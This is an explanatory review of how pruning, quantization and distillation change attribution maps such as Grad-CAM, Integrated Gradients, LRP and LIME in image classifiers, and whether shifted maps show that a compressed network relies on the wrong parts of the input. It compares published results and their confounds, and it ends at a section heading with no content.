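# Explanation maps after model compression, and whether a shifted map signals reliance on the wrong parts of the input

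## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Network compression reduces the memory and computation a neural network needs while keeping its accuracy close to the original. Engineers use it to fit models into cars, phones and wearable health monitors, which have little memory and cannot always connect to a server. An explanation map, also called an attribution map, scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. For an image, software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the picture, which a clinician or accident investigator might consult to see why the model gave its answer.

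Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, found that network compression and explanation maps interfere with each other. They compressed image classifiers and compared the maps before and after, using images that the networks still labelled correctly. The maps had shifted, in some cases off the object, and the researchers concluded that compressed networks "classify correctly but pay attention to wrong places".

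Reviewer 2, in the published reviews from NeurIPS (2020), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, thought the observation more valuable than the proposed remedy. The reviewer suggested that a deeper analysis might address why the maps move, whether other map methods show the same thing, and how maps can differ so much when accuracy hardly changes. The reviewer also asked whether a network whose attributions look wrong despite high accuracy is "actually less robust and more sensitive to wrong areas of the input". One could investigate this with ablation tests, which remove or replace part of an input and measure how the output changes.

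The question is whether explanation maps that look wrong after compression show that a model has become less robust, more sensitive to the wrong areas of the input, or both. Robustness is how well a model's output holds up when its input changes, for instance through noise, blur or a deliberate attack. Sensitivity to wrong areas concerns where in the input a change affects the output. A network could become fragile to noise over the whole image without depending more on the background. The phrase "look wrong" is also ambiguous, since a map might look wrong compared with the original network's map or with the outline of the object.

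### How compression works

The full model is the network before compression, and the compressed model is the network after it. Park and colleagues describe the usual sequence as training a full-size network, compressing it, and then fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the same data to recover lost accuracy. Further training can change an explanation map even without compression. A careful study therefore needs an uncompressed control, a second full-size model that is trained or fine-tuned again, to measure how much maps and behaviour vary without compression.

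Pruning deletes parts of the network. Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights, typically those closest to zero. Park and colleagues removed a fifth of the remaining weights, fine-tuned, and repeated the cycle sixteen times, which left about 3% of the original weights. The remaining weights are scattered irregularly through the network, and *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) points out that this pattern often brings no practical gain in computation without specialized hardware or software. Structured pruning removes whole filters, channels, neurons or layers. This leaves a smaller dense network that runs faster on standard hardware, but structured pruning can't remove as much of the network without harming it. An intermediate form deletes a fixed number of weights from every small group. *PQuantML* (2026) gives the example of deleting two in every four, which lets some NVIDIA chips double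 their effective throughput in matrix multiplication.

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. It converts 32-bit floating-point numbers to integers by rounding them and clipping the extremes. An 8-bit integer (INT8) can take 256 values and a 4-bit integer (INT4) only 16, so many slightly different weights become equal. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) distinguishes two methods. Post-training quantization converts a finished model without retraining it, using a small calibration dataset to set the scale of the integers. Quantization-aware training includes the rounding in the training process, which takes more computation but lets the weights adapt. Post-training quantization gives a cleaner comparison of explanation maps because any difference between them comes from the conversion alone.

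Distillation trains a new, smaller network (the student) to imitate the full one (the teacher). The student learns from the correct labels and from a loss that penalizes divergence between its output scores and the teacher's. In the experiments of Park and colleagues, the student started from random weights and had as few as an eighth of the teacher's channels in each layer. Because the student is trained to match the teacher's outputs but doesn't start with its weights, it can produce similar outputs through different computations.

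### How the maps are computed

*Understanding the Impact of Quantization on Model Explainability* (Chung, Kim and Choi, 2025) writes an explanation map as $M = \Phi(f, x)$, where $f$ is the model, $x$ the input and $\Phi$ the map method. Attribution drift is the difference between $\Phi(f_{\text{full}}, x)$ and $\Phi(f_{\text{compressed}}, x)$ for the same input. Four map methods recur in this literature, and they respond to different things inside a network.

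Grad-CAM works on a late layer of a convolutional network, where each channel $k$ holds a small grid of activations $A^k$. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the score $y^c$ for a class $c$, before the final conversion to probabilities, and compute how much it would change with each activation. Averaging those gradients over the $Z$ cells of a grid gives the channel a weight, and the map is the weighted sum of the grids:

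$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, so only evidence for the class remains. In VGG, a standard image network, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches over the image. If the image is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a small shift in a Grad-CAM map can result from the coarse grid.

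Integrated Gradients scores individual pixels, and answers a weakness of plain gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the weakness with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient gives the input no credit although it raised the output from 0 to 1. Their method starts from a neutral baseline $x'$, usually a black image, moves in a straight line to the real input, and adds up the gradients on the way:

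$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the input's score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the full change in output. In general, the scores sum to the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on the baseline. This property is called completeness.

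Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same at every layer. A neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ divides it among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, the activation $a_i$ times the connection weight $w_{ik}$:

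$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron whose relevance is 8, they receive 6 and 2. If they contributed 3 and −1, they receive 12 and −4, where the negative value marks evidence against the class. The formula breaks down when the contributions cancel and the denominator nears zero, so practitioners modify it. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) lists two main variants: one adds a small stabilizing constant, and the other, known as $\alpha_1\beta_0$, passes relevance only through positive contributions. Park and colleagues used the $\alpha_1\beta_0$ variant. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy, so two studies that report LRP maps may have computed them differently.

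LIME needs no access to the network's interior. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels (superpixels), grey out random selections of them, and record the model's output for each altered copy. They then fit a simple linear model $g$ to the results by minimizing

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2,$$

where $z$ is an altered image, $z'$ is the list of patches still visible in it, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of $g$, limited to a small number of patches, form the map. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) stresses that the segmentation defines which regions can receive a score at all. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a related limit: if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no choice of visible patches can express the reason. The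 samples are also random. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to that noise, but two runs on one unchanged model need not agree exactly, and some apparent drift can come from the sampling.

Sundararajan and colleagues hold that two networks that give equal outputs for every input should receive identical maps, even if they compute those outputs differently. Integrated Gradients meets this condition, and they show that LRP does not. An LRP map can therefore change just because a compressed network computes the same function in a different way. Grad-CAM depends on an internal layer, so it doesn't guarantee identical maps either. If an Integrated Gradients map changes, the function itself has changed somewhere between the baseline and the image, though perhaps only on darkened pictures that no camera would produce.

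### Similarity, localization and faithfulness

Studies of compression evaluate maps on three properties, and often treat a result on one as a result on another. Similarity is how closely the map agrees with the full model's map for the same input. Localization is how well the map falls inside a human-drawn outline of the object. Faithfulness is how well the map shows what the model that produced it depends on, so a compressed model's map is judged against the compressed model rather than the full model.

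Suppose a photograph shows a cow on the left, a wooden fence on the right and grass everywhere else. The full model's output depends on the grass, and its map marks the grass. The compressed model depends on the fence, so its score for "cow" drops sharply if the fence is painted over but hardly changes if the cow or the grass is. A map method might produce any of these maps for the compressed model.

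| The compressed model's map marks | Similar to the full model's map? | Localized on the cow? | Faithful to the compressed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the grass | yes | no | no |
| the cow | no | yes | no |
| the fence | no | no | yes |

The map highlighting the cow would reassure almost anyone, but it would be false. Only the map highlighting the fence shows the fault, even though it fails on similarity and localization.

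In practice, similarity to the full model's map and localization, the match to the object's outline, are hard to separate. A good full model's maps tend to fall on the object, so the two measures rise and fall together. Park and colleagues relied on this when they used the full model's maps in place of human outlines. Reviewer 1 objected that they had measured similarity and localization, but not whether the maps indicated how the compressed model makes its decisions. The reviewer thought it possible, though unlikely, that a compressed model would imitate the full model's map only superficially, and suggested altering the pixels that the map ranks lowest to see whether performance changed.

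The vocabulary is also confusing. Chung and colleagues use "fidelity" for similarity to the full model's map, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues use "local fidelity" for agreement with the model's own behaviour near the input, which is faithfulness. Chung and colleagues also describe quantized models as focusing on "irrelevant input features" because of where the maps fall. Selvaraju and colleagues tested localization and faithfulness separately. For localization, they compared the maps with outlines and boxes. For faithfulness, they covered patches of the image and checked whether Grad-CAM had marked the patches that changed the score. On uncompressed networks, the rank correlation between the Grad-CAM maps and the effects of covering patches was 0.254, which was higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 of three rival methods but still low. Rabbi and colleagues also measure faithfulness separately, by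 deleting the highest-ranked pixels or adding them back.

For localization, Park and colleagues report two numbers. Point accuracy is the share of images in which the map's highest value lies inside the outline. The AUC treats the map as a classifier of pixels into object and background, and summarizes how well it separates them over all possible thresholds. Map similarity has four common measures:

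- Pearson correlation measures whether the scores in two maps rise and fall together, after subtracting each map's average.
- Cosine similarity is the same calculation without subtracting the averages, $A \cdot B / (\lVert A \rVert \lVert B \rVert)$.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, combines the maps' means, variances and covariance into one score that reaches 1 for identical maps.
- Top-20% overlap takes the highest-scoring fifth of the pixels in each map and divides the number in both sets by the number in either.

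A score of 0.7 means different things on different measures. A Grad-CAM map has no negative values, so the cosine between two of them cannot fall below zero, and two diffuse maps can score high even if their peaks lie far apart. For top-20% overlap, two randomly chosen regions, each covering 20% of the map, score about 0.11. Park and colleagues add a distance between maps scaled to unit length, intending it to capture differences in intensity, but the square of that distance equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so for any single pair of maps it adds no information beyond the cosine.

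### Why background is only a stand-in for irrelevant

Reviewer 2's "wrong areas" are irrelevant regions, the parts of an input that should not affect the label. No dataset of ordinary photographs marks these regions, but researchers do have outlines of objects. They usually treat everything outside the outline as irrelevant and measure background sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when only the background changes.

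Reviewer 1 doubted that the object's outline is a good standard, because "cow" is a more likely answer against a green background than a pink one. Grass is real evidence for a cow in ordinary photographs, but a model that relies on it will lose that evidence when the cow stands on a beach. The reviewer still accepted that a map's peak should fall on the object. Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where Integrated Gradients marks pixels of the leaf as well as the insect. They warn that context may contribute to a prediction, so a low localization score need not mean a faulty map.

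The approximation also fails when irrelevant features lie inside the outline. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM showed that the network used the face and hairstyle. Both are part of the person, so a localization score would have counted them as correct, and a test that altered only the background would have missed the network's reliance on them. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

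## How far do maps move when a network is pruned or distilled?

Park and colleagues measured attribution drift under compression, and their reviewers believed they were the first to do so. They took VGG16, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on Pascal VOC 2012, a smaller set in which one photograph can contain several kinds of object. They then compressed it by distillation and by both kinds of pruning. Pascal VOC supplies object outlines for 1,449 of their held-out images, so they could score localization as well as similarity to the full model's map. Most of their maps came from Grad-CAM. They scored each network only on images it had labelled correctly, because they expected the map for a wrong answer to break down anyway.

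### Drift on Pascal VOC

All the compressed networks localized worse than the full model. In the table, mean average precision measures how reliably a network ranks photographs containing a given kind of object above those without it, averaged across the kinds of object. A perfect score is 100.

| Network | Mean average precision | AUC | Point accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 91.83 | 88.79 | 80.21 |
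| Unstructured pruning, about 97% of weights removed | 87.42 | 84.13 | 75.43 |
| Structured pruning, 70% of channels removed | 83.76 | 79.98 | 75.29 |
| Distilled student, half the channels | 83.75 | 82.53 | 72.01 |
| Distilled student, a quarter of the channels | 81.31 | 80.61 | 68.86 |
| Distilled student, an eighth of the channels | 76.91 | 78.74 | 67.26 |

The full model's map peaked outside the object in about one image in five, and the smallest student's did so in about one in three. The paper's examples, in which the peak moves off a bus, a cat or a sofa, therefore show failures rather than the typical image.

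The cosine similarity between a compressed network's map and the full model's was 0.790 after unstructured pruning. For the three distilled students, it fell with their size, from 0.705 to 0.650 to 0.563. Grad-CAM maps with no overlap would score 0, so 0.563 is a large shift. It is unclear how much of the shift compression caused, because two full-size networks trained separately would not agree perfectly either, and the paper doesn't report the similarity between such networks. According to the NeurIPS reviews, Reviewer 2 made a related complaint that the experiments lacked error bounds, but found the standard deviations that the researchers then supplied convincing.

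Park and colleagues repeated the localization scores with LRP and two related methods, Excitation Backprop and relative attributing propagation (RAP), which also pass relevance backwards through the layers. For the smallest student, AUC fell by about 10 points with Grad-CAM, 8 with Excitation Backprop, 6 with LRP and 4 with RAP. Point accuracy fell by 8 to 13 points across the four methods, so the effect is clearly not specific to Grad-CAM. But all four methods depend on a network's internal layers, and the researchers did not try Integrated Gradients, which gives identical maps for any two networks that compute the same function.

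### Whether accuracy was kept

Park and colleagues warn that compression can destroy a network's explanations "even with matched performance", but on Pascal VOC the compressed networks performed worse. Mean average precision fell by 4 points in the mildest case and by 15 in the smallest student. That student's F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, dropped from 78.44 to 52.51. Among the students, accuracy, localization and similarity all fell as the network shrank. The results therefore don't show whether the maps moved because of compression itself or because the networks had become worse at the task.

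Scoring only correct answers is a limited control because each network has its own set of correct images. The full model's average therefore includes photographs that the student got wrong. If harder photographs also produce worse maps, this makes the student's maps look better by comparison, and the gap on images that both networks got right would be larger than the published one. The scores also still include answers that the compressed network got right by a narrow margin.

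One pair of networks in the table has almost the same accuracy. Mean average precision is 83.76 for the network with structured pruning and 83.75 for the half-width student. The student's AUC is 2.6 points better, but its point accuracy is 3.3 points worse. So the compression method affects the map even at equal accuracy, but which method does more damage depends on the localization measure.

The distilled students also had a disadvantage unrelated to their size. The full model started from ImageNet weights, and the pruned networks inherited what it had learned there, but each student started from random weights and trained only on Pascal VOC, which has 5,717 training images. Their poor localization could come from this limited training as easily as from having fewer channels. Reviewer 4 suggested adding lightweight networks trained from scratch without a teacher, which would have helped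 to separate these causes, but the published tables don't include any.

### ImageNet, where accuracy held

In a second set of experiments, described in the NeurIPS supplement, Park and colleagues pruned VGG16 networks on ImageNet in a single step and then fine-tuned them for ten passes through the data. These experiments are closer to the case that puzzled the reviewers, where maps move although accuracy hardly changes.

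| Weights removed | Accuracy (%) | AUC | Point accuracy | Cosine with the full model's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 73.37 | 81.64 | 91.90 | – |
| 60% | 73.31 | 76.01 | 91.21 | 0.975 |
| 90% | 70.38 | 75.43 | 90.39 | 0.925 |

With 60% of the weights removed, accuracy was intact, the maps had barely changed by cosine similarity, and the peak moved off the object in fewer than one additional image in a hundred. Even at 90%, the cosine similarity was well above the 0.790 that ordinary unstructured pruning had produced on Pascal VOC. The large drift in this work thus comes from the networks that had lost accuracy. Where accuracy held, two of the three map measures hardly changed.

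The AUC is the exception, and its history calls for some caution. In the version the reviewers saw, the compressed networks had a higher AUC than the full one, and Reviewer 3 asked for an explanation. Park and colleagues corrected the full network's figure before publication, and the supplement now shows a loss of 5.6 points at 60% pruning. That loss depends entirely on the corrected figure and seems a little inconsistent with the other results, since pruning from 60% to 90% moved the maps further by cosine but lowered the AUC by only another 0.6 points. Both measures can still be right, because the AUC depends on the ranking of every pixel, including the faint ones, while the brightest pixels dominate the cosine.

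The 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlines have labels from outside the thousand classes the networks had learned, so the researchers could not exclude wrong predictions and mapped whichever class each network ranked highest. They also suspect that ImageNet is an easy case for localization, because most of its photographs show one object in the centre. A network whose maps always highlight the centre would keep a high localization score, and maps of two unrelated photographs might also have a high cosine. To test structured pruning, they removed a tenth of the channels from another convolutional network, ResNet34, and obtained a cosine of 0.982. The supplement lists no localization scores for the full ResNet34, so it doesn't show how pruning affected its localization.

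### Students compared with their teachers

Distillation appears to bring a student's maps closer to its teacher's, even though the cosine similarity between them remains low. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) compared the teacher's Grad-CAM maps with those of two networks of the same design, one distilled from the teacher and one trained independently. For each of 5,000 test images, the researchers recorded which network's map was closer to the teacher's by cosine similarity. If distillation made no difference, each network's map would be closer about half the time. The distilled student's map was closer more than half the time with all three distillation techniques they tried, though the margin varied.

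Distillation therefore makes a student's maps more like the teacher's than they would have been if the same small network had been trained alone. This changes how to read Park and colleagues' figure of 0.563, because the maps of a student that size trained only on the labels might have matched the full model's even less. There was no particular reason to expect a new network with its own starting weights and a fraction of the channels to reproduce the old maps, so the distance between the two maps is better read as what distillation failed to transfer.

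*Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, 2024) reports the comparison that Reviewer 4 had wanted, in a small experiment with matched accuracy. The teacher was a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters, and the student was a MobileNetV3 with a tenth as many. A weight $\lambda$ set the balance between the two parts of the training loss. At $\lambda = 0$ a student learned only from the correct labels, and at $\lambda = 1$ only from the teacher's outputs. The researchers trained five students at each of five settings of $\lambda$. On 50 ImageNet classes, the teacher reached 81.45% accuracy, and the students' average accuracy ranged from 80.46% to 84.43% across these settings. The researchers then compared maps from Grad-CAM and three of its variants with object outlines.

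The distilled students localized worse than their teacher even though they classified about as well. Among the students, those trained on labels alone localized best, and those trained on a mixture of labels and teacher outputs localized worst. All the students had the same architecture, so something about the distillation contributed to the poor maps, not just the students' small size.

This seems to conflict with the finding that distilled maps move towards the teacher's, because a student that imitates a well-localized teacher should localize better. The two studies used different measures and networks, so they don't strictly contradict each other. An extreme setting may explain the difference. Wilfling and colleagues divided the output scores by a "temperature" of 50 before comparing student and teacher, which makes the teacher's probabilities for all classes nearly equal and may leave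 the student little to imitate. They describe their study as small, with one pair of architectures and one dataset.

Some comparisons are made by eye. *Explainable Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows heatmaps from Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, for tissue samples and chest X-rays. It describes the teacher's and student's maps as marking similar regions, and the student's as tighter on an X-ray without COVID. Side-by-side examples can show that such agreement is possible, but not how common it is.

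### Pruned convolutional networks and transformers

Later pruning studies disagree even about the direction of the change. Tan (2024), in *Evaluating Explanation Robustness to Model Pruning*, removed only the least important neurons and reported that explanations were "dramatically corrupted" while predictions did not noticeably change. Two studies led by Sanish Suwal found nearly the reverse. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers of American and German traffic signs and concluded that pruning made the maps easier to read and more faithful.

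Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, then moved to photographs, with a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy hardly suffered. It was 84.15% before pruning, 85.58% with 30% of the weights removed and 83.99% with 70% removed. The researchers measured how concentrated each map was with the Gini index. If $\phi_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest absolute score among $d$ pixels, then

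$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\phi_{(k)}}{\lVert \phi \rVert_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}.$$

The concentration index is 0 when four pixels have equal scores and 0.75 when one of them holds the entire score. Its maximum approaches 1 as the number of pixels grows. Concentration rose with light pruning, peaked near 10% for plain gradients and near 20% for Integrated Gradients, then levelled off. The index ignores position, so a map concentrated on a patch of sky gets the same score as one equally concentrated on a parachute.

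The researchers judged by eye where the maps fell. In their example images, pruning 10–30% of the weights sharpened the maps around the object, but background noise began to return at about 50%. They also extracted recurring visual patterns, or concepts, from the network's activations for the parachute class. Before pruning, the most influential concept showed bright canopies against clear sky. From 30% pruning onward, they saw the object's features increasingly mixed with unrelated textures and water scenes, and by 70% most concepts below the top one were mixed or irrelevant. Because accuracy had not changed, this is the closest result in the pruning literature to what Park and colleagues originally described, though it comes from inspecting a single class.

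Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, measured map position directly and across more architectures. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and ResNet50, and two vision transformers, ViT-B/32 and SwinV2, on ImageNet. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how much each patch should draw on the others. The researchers repeatedly removed the 20% of weights closest to zero and retrained, until almost no weights remained. They then used two localization scores to compare the maps with the object outlines in Pascal VOC. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of a map's total score that falls inside the outline. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the map's top-scoring pixels that fall inside the outline, where the number of pixels considered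 equals the number in the outline.

In the convolutional networks, both scores held steady or rose as accuracy fell. Accuracy and localization also improved together at 15% sparsity (the share of weights removed) for ResNet18 and about 26% for ResNet50. The transformers mostly lost localization along with accuracy, but the result depended on the type of map. For ViT-B/32, Integrated Gradients maps deteriorated while maps of the network's own attention weights stayed stable. For SwinV2, Grad-CAM scores were higher at sparsities between 87.5% and 98.5%, which the researchers regard as a special case.

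The convolutional networks lost accuracy while their maps settled more firmly on the object, which makes it hard to treat localization as a sign that a network is working well. Either the networks got worse at using what the maps mark, or the maps are no longer a good guide to what the networks use. The Pascal VOC outlines add some uncertainty, because the networks had learned ImageNet's classes and the highest-scoring class need not be the outlined object. Cassano and colleagues conclude that pruning generally degrades interpretability, with some exceptions, which is harsher than their convolutional scores suggest. They also cite earlier work by Ghosh and Batmanghelich, who found that Grad-CAM's most relevant pixels shifted from objects to background as pruning progressed, and by Weber, Merkle and colleagues, who found that light pruning of VGG improved explanations and heavy pruning harmed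 them.

### Vanishing gradients in medical classifiers

Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, varied the rule for choosing which weights to delete. They tested two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) on chest X-rays with 20 labels and skin images with eight, at sparsities from 0% to 95% in steps of 5 points, with three random seeds per configuration. They compared the Grad-CAM maps of the pruned and unpruned networks by top-20% overlap.

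They compared four rules. L1 pruning deletes the weights closest to zero, and random pruning deletes weights by lot. SNIP estimates how much the training loss depends on each weight $\theta_i$ and deletes those with the smallest value of

$$\left|\theta_i \,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i}\right|.$$

GraSP keeps the weights that best preserve the flow of gradients during later training. The overlap curves differed in shape across pruning methods. With L1 pruning, the maps were almost identical to the originals at low sparsity, then collapsed abruptly at high sparsity, at about the point where predictions collapsed. SNIP's maps drifted gradually and stayed closest to the originals at extreme sparsity. GraSP's maps changed immediately and then held fairly steady. Random pruning destroyed the agreement with the original maps almost immediately.

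To find the cause, Khalid and colleagues examined gradients and activations in the networks at 95% sparsity. Grad-CAM weights each channel by its gradients, so a channel whose gradients are zero adds nothing to the map. In the X-ray ResNet-50, 29% of these gradients were near zero before pruning, compared with 30% after SNIP, 76% after GraSP, 97% after random pruning and 100% after L1 pruning. But only 3% of the activations were near zero after L1 pruning, down from 58% in the unpruned network. The internal features were still active, but small changes in them barely affected the class score, so Grad-CAM gave them almost no weight.

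The researchers call this explanation plausible, but uniformly smaller gradients would not change the maps, because every map was rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If pruning shrank all the gradients by a factor of a thousand, each channel's weight would shrink by the same factor and the rescaled map would look the same as before. For the map to change, the gradients must vanish entirely or lose their pattern across channels, and counting values below a fixed threshold can't distinguish either case from uniform shrinking. In DenseNet-121, for example, over 90% of gradients were near zero after GraSP and 98% were after random pruning, yet the researchers judged GraSP's maps to be generally meaningful and the maps from random pruning to be frequently diffuse or nearly blank.

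The researchers note a confound in their comparison of pruning rules. They applied SNIP and GraSP before training on the medical images and then trained the sparse network, but they applied L1 and random pruning to trained networks and did no retraining. SNIP's advantage over L1 could therefore come from the later training, which might have restored the missing gradients. The rule itself still matters, because results differed between SNIP and GraSP, which were both followed by training, and between L1 and random pruning, which were not.

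Rare conditions generally lost accuracy earlier and more severely than common ones under all four rules, but their maps did not consistently drift earlier. Unlike Park and colleagues, Khalid and colleagues made a map for every condition present in an image, whether or not the pruned network still detected it. Some of the collapse they measured therefore comes from diagnoses the network could no longer make, and in those cases a blank map may describe the network accurately.

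### Why the results disagree

Sparsity explains part of the disagreement. The improvements mostly appear when pruning removes 10–30% of the weights, and the clearest damage when it removes 90% or more. But the same percentage can affect accuracy differently on different tasks. A ResNet-18 trained on ten classes can lose 70% of its weights with no drop in accuracy, whereas VGG16 on a thousand classes lost 3 points at 90%. A better guide to map drift than the percentage is probably how close the network is to a sharp drop in accuracy. L1 pruning in the medical networks fits this, since maps and predictions deteriorated sharply together.

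Retraining matters at least as much. According to Suwal and colleagues, Tan's corrupted explanations came from networks pruned without fine-tuning. Suwal and colleagues instead reset the surviving weights to their original random values after each round of pruning and trained again. Their pruned model is effectively a new sparse network trained nearly from the beginning, and its maps could differ from the original network's for that reason alone.

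Very few studies include an uncompressed control that would show how much fine-tuning alone changes the maps. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of pruned vision transformers, fine-tuned a dense copy of the network without removing any weights. It scored each map by adding pixels to a blank image in the order the map ranked them. Fine-tuning alone raised the maps' advantage over a random order from 0.20 to 0.32, an increase of more than half.

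The choice of images and map methods accounts for much of the remaining differences between studies. Pascal VOC photographs often have several objects away from the centre, so maps can go wrong more easily there than on ImageNet or on small images of traffic signs. Grad-CAM depends directly on the gradients at one late layer and fails when they vanish. Integrated Gradients can respond differently in the same network, as it did in ViT-B/32. The choice of measure also matters, because a map can become more concentrated while moving off the object. Studies that found improvement often measured concentration, while those that found damage more often measured agreement with the old map or with an outline.

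### The shortcut hypothesis

Park and colleagues propose that the maps drift because compression forces a network to fit its decision procedure into a smaller space. In their account, the network replaces its usual procedure with shortcuts and hints that people can't interpret, and the deformed map is a sign of this. If they are right, a shifted map would be evidence that the network relies on the wrong areas, which Reviewer 2 had asked about. Park and colleagues ran no experiment to test the idea. Reviewer 3 had asked why fine-tuning does not repair the maps, and still considered this unexplained after reading their reply.

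Smaller students drifted further, as the hypothesis predicts, but their loss of accuracy could also explain this. Two results count against the claim that the drift is caused by a lack of capacity. In Wilfling and colleagues' experiment, equally small networks localized better when they were trained without a teacher. When Park and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the full model's map, their smallest student reached an AUC of 88.06, close to the full model's 88.79, with no additional channels. Even a network that small can therefore produce a map that falls on the object, though this doesn't show which parts of the input the network depends on.

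Vanishing gradients, rather than shortcuts, could explain the most extreme cases. Grad-CAM failed on the medical networks after L1 pruning because almost no gradient remained to compute it from, which can happen whether or not a network has adopted a shortcut. Vanishing gradients are a less convincing explanation for Park and colleagues' networks, which were all trained after being made smaller and still produced maps that agreed fairly well with the outlines.

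A few observations concern what compressed networks respond to. Cassano and colleagues show a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, that ResNet50 labelled first as a sturgeon, then as a chameleon and finally as a Komodo dragon as pruning progressed. Meanwhile, the maps increasingly highlighted scales and the pattern of a net. They interpret this as a growing dependence on texture, but it is only one photograph, and the unpruned network had already misclassified it. They also tested all four networks on 17 sets of distorted images. Accuracy generally fell with pruning, but ResNet18 improved at several stages on silhouettes, which have a shape but no texture, whereas a network that was coming to rely more on texture should have done worse on them.

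The most direct behavioural test comes from natural language processing. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (2021) uses sentence pairs that earlier researchers had divided into easy examples, which a model can solve by superficial cues, and hard ones. Compressed models overfitted the easy examples, gave overconfident answers on them and generalized poorly to the hard ones. The paper suggests that compressed models are more prone to pick up spurious correlations, and the results fit the shortcut idea well. But the experiment involves no explanation maps, so it can't show that a model that relies more on shortcuts also has a map that has shifted more. Testing that link in an image classifier would require measuring, in the same compressed networks, how far the map moved and how much the output changes when the suspected shortcut is removed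 from the picture.

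## How far do maps move when a network is quantized?

Post-training quantization separates the effect of compression from that of retraining, which most studies of pruning and distillation mix together. Rabbi and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained convolutional networks on two tasks, telling pizza from steak in 1,250 photographs and telling bikes from bicycles in 1,000 photographs from Bangladesh. They then reduced the weights to 8 and 4 bits with GPFQ, which chooses each neuron's rounded weights to keep the layer's output close to the original, and left the activations at full precision. The table shows the average Pearson correlation between each quantized network's maps and the full-precision network's maps.

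| Network | Grad-CAM, INT8 | Grad-CAM, INT4 | LIME, INT8 | LIME, INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

How far maps move depends more on the network than on the number of bits. DenseNet161 at 4 bits stays closer to its original maps than ResNet18 does at 8 bits. For EfficientNet-B0, the top-20% overlap between the original and 8-bit LIME maps is 0.143, not far above the 0.11 expected from two random regions. Its 8-bit and 4-bit LIME maps correlate at only 0.162, so the original, 8-bit and 4-bit versions produce three nearly unrelated maps. The shifted maps still did about as well as the originals in deletion and insertion tests of faithfulness.

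Rabbi and colleagues don't report a repeated LIME run on an unchanged network, which would show how much of the drift comes from random sampling. Sampling probably doesn't explain all of it, because DenseNet161's maps agree almost perfectly under the same procedure. It could matter more in a network whose output changes little when patches are hidden, since the coefficients are then small and noise can easily exceed them.

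Rabbi and colleagues attribute EfficientNet-B0's fragility to compound scaling, a rule for enlarging a network's depth, width and input size together. This seems unlikely, because B0 is the base network that the rule enlarges to produce the rest of the family. The two most fragile networks, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV2, both rely on depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately. That is a more plausible cause, but the study doesn't test it.

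### The same architectures on ImageNet

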